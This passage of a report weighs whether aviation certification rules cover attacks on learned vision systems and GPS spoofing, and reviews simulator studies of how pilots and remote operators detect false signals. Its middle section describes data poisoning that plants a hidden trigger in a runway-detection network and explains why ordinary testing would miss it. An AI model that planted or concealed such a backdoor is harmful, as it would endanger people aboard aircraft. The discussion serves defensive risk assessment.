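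The most serious threat condition is a false position that the system presents as valid. If the software places the touchdown point one kilometre too close, the aircraft will be about 52 metres too low on a normal approach. Pilots would probably notice the error in clear weather if the system were only advising them. If the system were controlling a landing in fog, the same error could be catastrophic. Reporting no position is much safer, as long as the crew has time to abandon the landing.

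The risk assessment then traces the possible routes to that false position, one of which is an altered update. DO-326A handles this route well, because the aircraft can check a digital signature and reject a file that did not come from the manufacturer. Testers can try to load a forged file and see whether the computer accepts it.

A signature does not protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the training data so that the network learns a hidden fault. The manufacturer would sign the faulty network, believing it to be sound. The network might work normally until the image contained a particular mark beside the runway, then shift its estimate of the runway's corners.

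Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this. If a fraction q of possible test images contains the mark, the chance that none of n randomly chosen images contains it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − q)ⁿ

If the mark appears in one image in 10,000, a test set the size of LARD's synthetic one (2,221 images) has about an 80% chance of containing no marked images. If one did appear, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary error. The attacker might also use a mark that appears on no real airfield, which testing on genuine images, however extensive, would not find.

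The manufacturer can reduce the risk by limiting access to the training data, inspecting unusual images and training a second network on images from a different source. If both networks are trained on the same public collection, they may learn the same hidden fault. Inspectors can check these precautions, but there appears to be no accepted certification test to show that a finished network has no hidden trigger.

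Model theft means copying the network's weights, either from the developer or from a computer removed from an aircraft. Theft alone may not affect safety, because it changes nothing on the aircraft, but it lets an attacker prepare a white-box attack. The risk assessment should therefore treat theft as making a later attack more likely. Encryption and access controls help protect the weights, and conventional security tests can check these controls. However, manufacturers should not rely on secrecy, because the *FlyTrap* attack on drones worked without the makers' software.

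For an adversarial pattern on the ground, the manufacturer would ideally prove that:

position error < T for every approach x and every attack a in A

Testing a runway camera against adversarial attacks requires two definitions, the largest safe error and the set of attacks the system must withstand. No regulator appears to have defined that set of attacks. The definition would need to limit the size, location and colours of the attacker's pattern, and what the attacker knows. Without these limits, a manufacturer could choose weak attacks and pass its own test. Existing mathematical proofs of robustness usually do not cover printed patches, which change the image more than the proofs assume.

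More random testing is not a substitute for testing against deliberate attacks. If a system passes 300,000 independent random tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 100,000 similar tests. That figure does not apply when someone searches for an input that makes the system fail, as Julian and colleagues did in their taxiing study.

| Attack | Where it enters | Rules that apply | Can an accepted test settle it? |
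|---|---|---|---|
| Forged update | Aircraft's loading port | DO-326A and DO-355A | Yes, by testing signatures and access controls |
| Data poisoning | Training data or a supplier's network | Part-IS, and DO-326A if the fault reaches the aircraft | No test for hidden triggers |
| Model theft | Developer's network or a removed computer | Part-IS, and DO-326A as a step towards another attack | Partly, by testing access controls |
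| Image altered on board | Link between camera and computer | DO-326A | Yes, for protection of the link |
| Printed pattern | Scene in front of the camera | Unclear under the security definition | No |

The manufacturer could still seek approval by limiting what the detector may do. The aircraft could compare the position estimated from the camera with data from an inertial system and a landing beam, and discard the camera's estimate if they disagree. Regulators could evaluate that comparison with familiar methods. However, the restriction would make the camera less useful, because it could not guide a landing alone when the other sources were unavailable.

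### Do the existing rules suffice?

Supporters of the existing rules can point to their breadth. DO-326A is not tied to a particular technology, and the FAA's conditions require protection from "all adverse impacts" of electronic security threats. Safety rules also require equipment to work in foreseeable conditions, whatever causes a failure. If a network's behaviour is too uncertain, the regulator can refuse to approve the network or limit its use. Supporters can also argue that a detailed rule for today's neural networks might soon be obsolete.

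GAO partly supports this view, having found that the FAA's special conditions and proposed rule align with all the key practices it had identified for reducing cybersecurity risks to avionics. However, GAO drew those practices partly from RTCA's standards, which manufacturers already use to satisfy the FAA. The finding shows that the process is complete by accepted standards, not that those standards cover forged radio signals or adversarial patterns. In a separate audit in September, GAO found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks from radio attacks.

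Critics can answer that a general duty to manage risk has little effect if nobody agrees on how to measure it. Two manufacturers could test similar runway detectors against very different attacks and both report success. One might also treat a printed pattern as a security threat under the definition, while the other avoids the duty by calling it an unusual marking. The rules also apply mainly when a company seeks approval for a new design or a change, so they do little for the many existing aircraft whose receivers accept false signals.

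The existing rules suit aircraft networks well, but the critics are right about inputs from outside. The FAA could state that its security process covers every form of satellite-signal spoofing, including meaconing. Learned vision also needs an agreed set of attacks and a limit on the error they cause. The FAA could require these without waiting for a general rule by writing special conditions for the first airliner that depends on a learned runway detector, as it did for the first airliner with connected networks.

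## Does removing the pilot weaken the defence against false signals?

Today's procedures rely on a crew to recognise and respond to spoofing. Large airliners carry at least two pilots, but manufacturers have proposed leaving one alone at the controls during cruise, and other companies are developing cargo aircraft and air taxis with no pilot on board. Whether these changes weaken the defence against false signals depends on what the missing pilot would have noticed and whether software can detect it instead.

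### What EASA's study found

EASA commissioned a study of two ways to reduce an airliner's crew. In the first, one pilot would fly alone for 2 to 2.5 hours of a long cruise while the other rested. In the second, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, the first option could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots. It now plans to try new cockpit technology in two-pilot aircraft before it considers reducing the crew. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that single-pilot airliners would also need more research and new technology. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its own work.

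This does not prove that flying with one pilot is unsafe. Manufacturers gave the researchers few details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work.

The study also covers spoofing only briefly. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives it as an example of a failure that triggers no alarm, so detecting it depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. The simulator events it describes include an engine fire, a medical emergency and a complex system failure, but not a false position.

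### The pilots' case

Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association told The Irish Times that spoofing makes it crucial to have two pilots who can monitor the aircraft's signals and intervene. A pilot can notice that the displayed wind makes no sense, or that a coastline is not where the map shows it. Pilots can also ask a controller where they are, and stop using a system even if it reports no fault. IFALPA's *GNSS interference, Pilots Perspective* (2024) points out that current procedures require crews to deselect satellite navigation themselves, because a false position can spread to other systems.

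IFALPA (2026) warns that some of these knock-on effects are poorly understood and crews can't always see them. This strengthens the argument for keeping people on board, because engineers can't program a specific response to a failure they haven't anticipated. The Allied Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, says spoofing can degrade many systems at once. With two pilots, one can fly while the other works out what has failed.

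A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one of EASA's simulator trials, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error came to light only after the resting pilot returned. The benefit depends on how independent the two pilots are:

chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses when the first has

If two pilots each miss a false position 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if they look at the same convincing map, the second might miss 80% of the errors that the first missed. Both would then miss a false position 16% of the time, so the second pilot would add little protection.

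A sleeping pilot would be of little help against spoofing. Crews who prevented wider failures by disconnecting GPS had to do so within about a minute, and grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The pilot left at the controls may not be alert either. In another of the trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot flying.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that reducing crews puts economic gains ahead of safety.

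### The developers' case

Manufacturers told EASA's researchers that existing automation allows one pilot to manage long periods of cruise. The argument for using automation against spoofing is that software can compare satellite, inertial and beacon positions many times a second throughout the flight. *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) cites a test in which a small drone used its camera and inertial sensors to detect spoofing within 250 milliseconds. Software also doesn't tire, and it applies the same rule to every alarm, whereas crews may learn to ignore them.

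Developers can also argue that a new aircraft can be designed without the shared dependence on GPS found in today's aircraft. Its systems could use separate sources of position and time, and its software could keep an inertial position that GPS never corrects. Some small aircraft already have systems that land automatically if the pilot is incapacitated. ALPA, a US pilots' union, and AIA, the aerospace manufacturers' association, accept in a joint paper that an aircraft's own systems can deal with some cyber threats.

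People are not a dependable safeguard either. The air ambulance in New Mexico had two pilots and a controller's help when it hit a mountain, and crews approaching Washington obeyed false collision alerts, as the rules required.

However, the protection that developers promise is hard to check. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) write in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* that manufacturers are developing defences against jamming and spoofing but do not publish the details. Constant comparison with inertial data is not enough by itself, because it can miss a slow drift. In a simulation for *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019), software detected a constant false offset in a drone's position. *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) emulates a harder attack, which keeps the errors below the drone's alarm threshold, and uses four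 cameras on the ground to provide an independent position.

Unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so experiments are better evidence than either side's statements.

### Airline pilots facing false alerts and a false landing beam

Smith and colleagues, who published their full results in 2020, tested 30 pilots with current or recent Airbus A320 qualifications. Each flew alone in a simulator built from two gaming computers, while an experimenter pressed buttons on request and relayed air traffic controllers' messages. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about 30 minutes, with a different false signal on each. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what would happen or when.

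| False signal | What the pilots faced | What the 30 pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | A "pull up" alarm about 500 feet (150 metres) above the ground on approach | 20 abandoned the first landing and 10 landed; 12 eventually switched the system off |
| Collision alerts | A series of false aircraft during the flight | 15 limited TCAS to traffic advisories, 11 switched it off and 4 left it fully on |
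| Landing beam | A glide path leading to the far end of the runway | 26 abandoned the first approach and 4 corrected their path by eye and landed |

All 30 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the glide path, but often late. Those who abandoned the approach did so at an average height of 930 feet (283 metres), just over a minute before touchdown. Many realised only when they could see the lights beside the runway, so they might not have noticed in fog.

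Most pilots also recognised the false aircraft, although the study gives no exact rate. They received an average of 4.5 resolution advisories before limiting the system to traffic advisories, and all but one pilot followed these commands. Two pilots returned to their departure airport. In the terrain test, seven of the ten who landed at the first attempt had identified the alarm as false, and five said good weather helped them decide to continue.

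The unions are therefore right that pilots stop using systems they distrust, but switching off a system also removes its protection against real dangers. Pilots switched off the attacked system in 38% of cases across the terrain and collision tests. After the false glide path, nine pilots chose a satellite approach instead, which was sensible in the simulator but would have failed if the attacker had also spoofed GPS.

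None of the flights ended in a major incident. But the study had no two-pilot crews, so it can't show how much a second pilot would have helped, and it didn't compare the pilots with software. Every pilot met the false signals in the same order, which may have made them more suspicious by the last flight. Of the 30 pilots, 26 felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator.

Smith and colleagues also cite earlier simulator research. In one study, pilots under attack became worse at monitoring their instruments, but warnings helped. In another, pilots noticed most but not all attacks on their navigation and flight management systems.

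### Student pilots facing GPS spoofing

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. On a flight to Fort Myers, Florida, false distances and courses led towards another airport. On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the instruments overstated the speed and showed a course towards the parallel runway. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to zero.

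The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, ranging from 52.3 seconds for beginners to 42.0 for the most experienced group. All of them seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. The more experienced students were more likely to use the radio when unsure, but they too showed little awareness of spoofing. The researchers recorded which students were misled or lost control, but published no overall detection rate.

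The students had a harder task than pilots on a real flight in that they had no alarms and no controller to ask. But the simulator couldn't falsify the moving map, so students on the Fort Myers flight could have found their true position by looking at it. On the other two flights, the simulator also falsified the airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure, not GPS. This made a failed instrument a reasonable first guess, so the study is weak evidence of how often pilots would misdiagnose real spoofing.

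Even so, slow responses are a weakness of relying on people. An airliner covers about 12 kilometres in the 46.7 seconds the students took to react to a problem, and they had not necessarily identified it by then.

### When the pilot is on the ground

A remote pilot may have less information than a pilot on board. The map at the control station normally shows the position the aircraft reports. If spoofing has falsified that position, the map still looks normal, and the remote pilot can't feel an unexpected turn or look out of a window.

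A camera can provide the missing view. Duke University built a simulator in which the map shows a drone's false position while the video shows the ground beneath its true one. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied how operators compare the two. In one of the group's experiments, each operator supervised several drones. Operators detected more than 80% of the attacks in 65% of sessions, but 17% of operators lost at least one drone.

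Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) involve people because some attacks can escape automatic comparison of the drone's sensors. But the video helps only if the operator has time to look and can recognise the ground. It helps little over open sea or in cloud, and an attacker might jam the video link as well.

Spoofing can also defeat a drone's fallbacks. Many consumer drones change flight mode when they lose GPS, but spoofing may not trigger the change. Returning home is no safer, because a drone that has computed its position wrongly by 2 kilometres will miss home by the same distance.

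A better fallback would respond to doubtful data as well as missing data. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists as a subject for future research flight controls that reduce a drone's autonomy when they detect possible spoofing. It also reports that spoofing has interfered with US border agency drones near Mexico. There appears to be little public evidence on how uncrewed cargo aircraft or air taxis would handle a false position.

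Some proposals for single-pilot airliners include an operator on the ground who supervises several flights and takes over if needed. Rutten and colleagues question whether the radio link would be secure and how well a bored operator would cope with a sudden emergency. During spoofing, the operator would also need the aircraft's position from radar or another independent source, because the aircraft's own data would contain the same error.

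### Does the crew have information that the software lacks?

Pilots have an advantage over software when they can see or hear something that its sensors don't measure, such as the runway lights in the landing test. Engineers could add a camera, but pilots might still be better at judging an unfamiliar combination of clues.

Researchers could test this by repeating the same flights with two pilots, one pilot, one pilot assisted by software, and software alone. The flights should include sudden jumps and slow drifts in the reported position, ordinary faults, and no faults, in both clear weather and cloud. Researchers would then compare how often and how quickly each group detected a false position, and how often it rejected a true one. If two pilots beat the software only in clear weather, a better camera might be enough to replace their view. If they also beat it in cloud, something else would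 have to explain the advantage, such as their judgement or what they heard on the radio.

### Can a controller still help?

Controllers with radar can give headings to a remote pilot if the control link works, just as they can to a crew on board. They can't do this over most of the ocean, and they may not see a small drone. GAO notes that US rules generally prohibit small drones from broadcasting ADS-B.

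EASA warns that widespread interference can also overload controllers. If 20 aircraft need headings and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits almost ten minutes, during which an airliner travels more than 140 kilometres.

A useful test would simulate a control centre handling many spoofed aircraft at once, with different mixes of crewed and uncrewed traffic. Researchers could measure how long each aircraft waited for a usable heading and how often two aircraft came too close. Repeating the test without radar, and then without the control link, would show how much safety depends on each.

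### What is a safe fallback without a trusted position?

A small drone can often hover or land where it is, although the ground below may be a busy road. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. An air taxi that takes off vertically can hover, but only while its battery lasts. Even an inertial system as good as an airliner's could be wrong by 300 to 600 metres after ten minutes. That might be accurate enough to reach the right district, but not to find a landing pad without a camera or a local beacon.

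A fair test would compare crewed and uncrewed aircraft over complete flights. Researchers could remove or falsify the position data at random points on realistic routes, then count how many aircraft of each kind landed safely on their remaining fuel or battery power. The test should include bad weather and closed landing sites, because a fallback that works only when the nearest site is open and visible offers little protection.

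### Could one attack affect a whole fleet?

Aircraft that run identical software may all fail in the same way. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of defeating each of 100 aircraft. If the outcomes are independent, five aircraft fail on average, and there is almost no chance that all 100 will. If the software is identical and either all the aircraft fail or none do, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail at once.

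Crews share receivers, training and procedures, so their responses are not fully independent. But the pilots in the 2020 study responded to the same false signals in very different ways, which makes it less likely that every crew would make the same mistake. With identical software, one update can correct the whole fleet after an attack, but that is too late for aircraft already in the air.

Researchers could test whether removing the pilot weakens the defence by feeding the same false signals to many copies of one system, to a mixture of different systems, and to human crews. They should compare both the average number of failures and the largest number that happen at once, because controllers may be able to help five lost aircraft but not 100.
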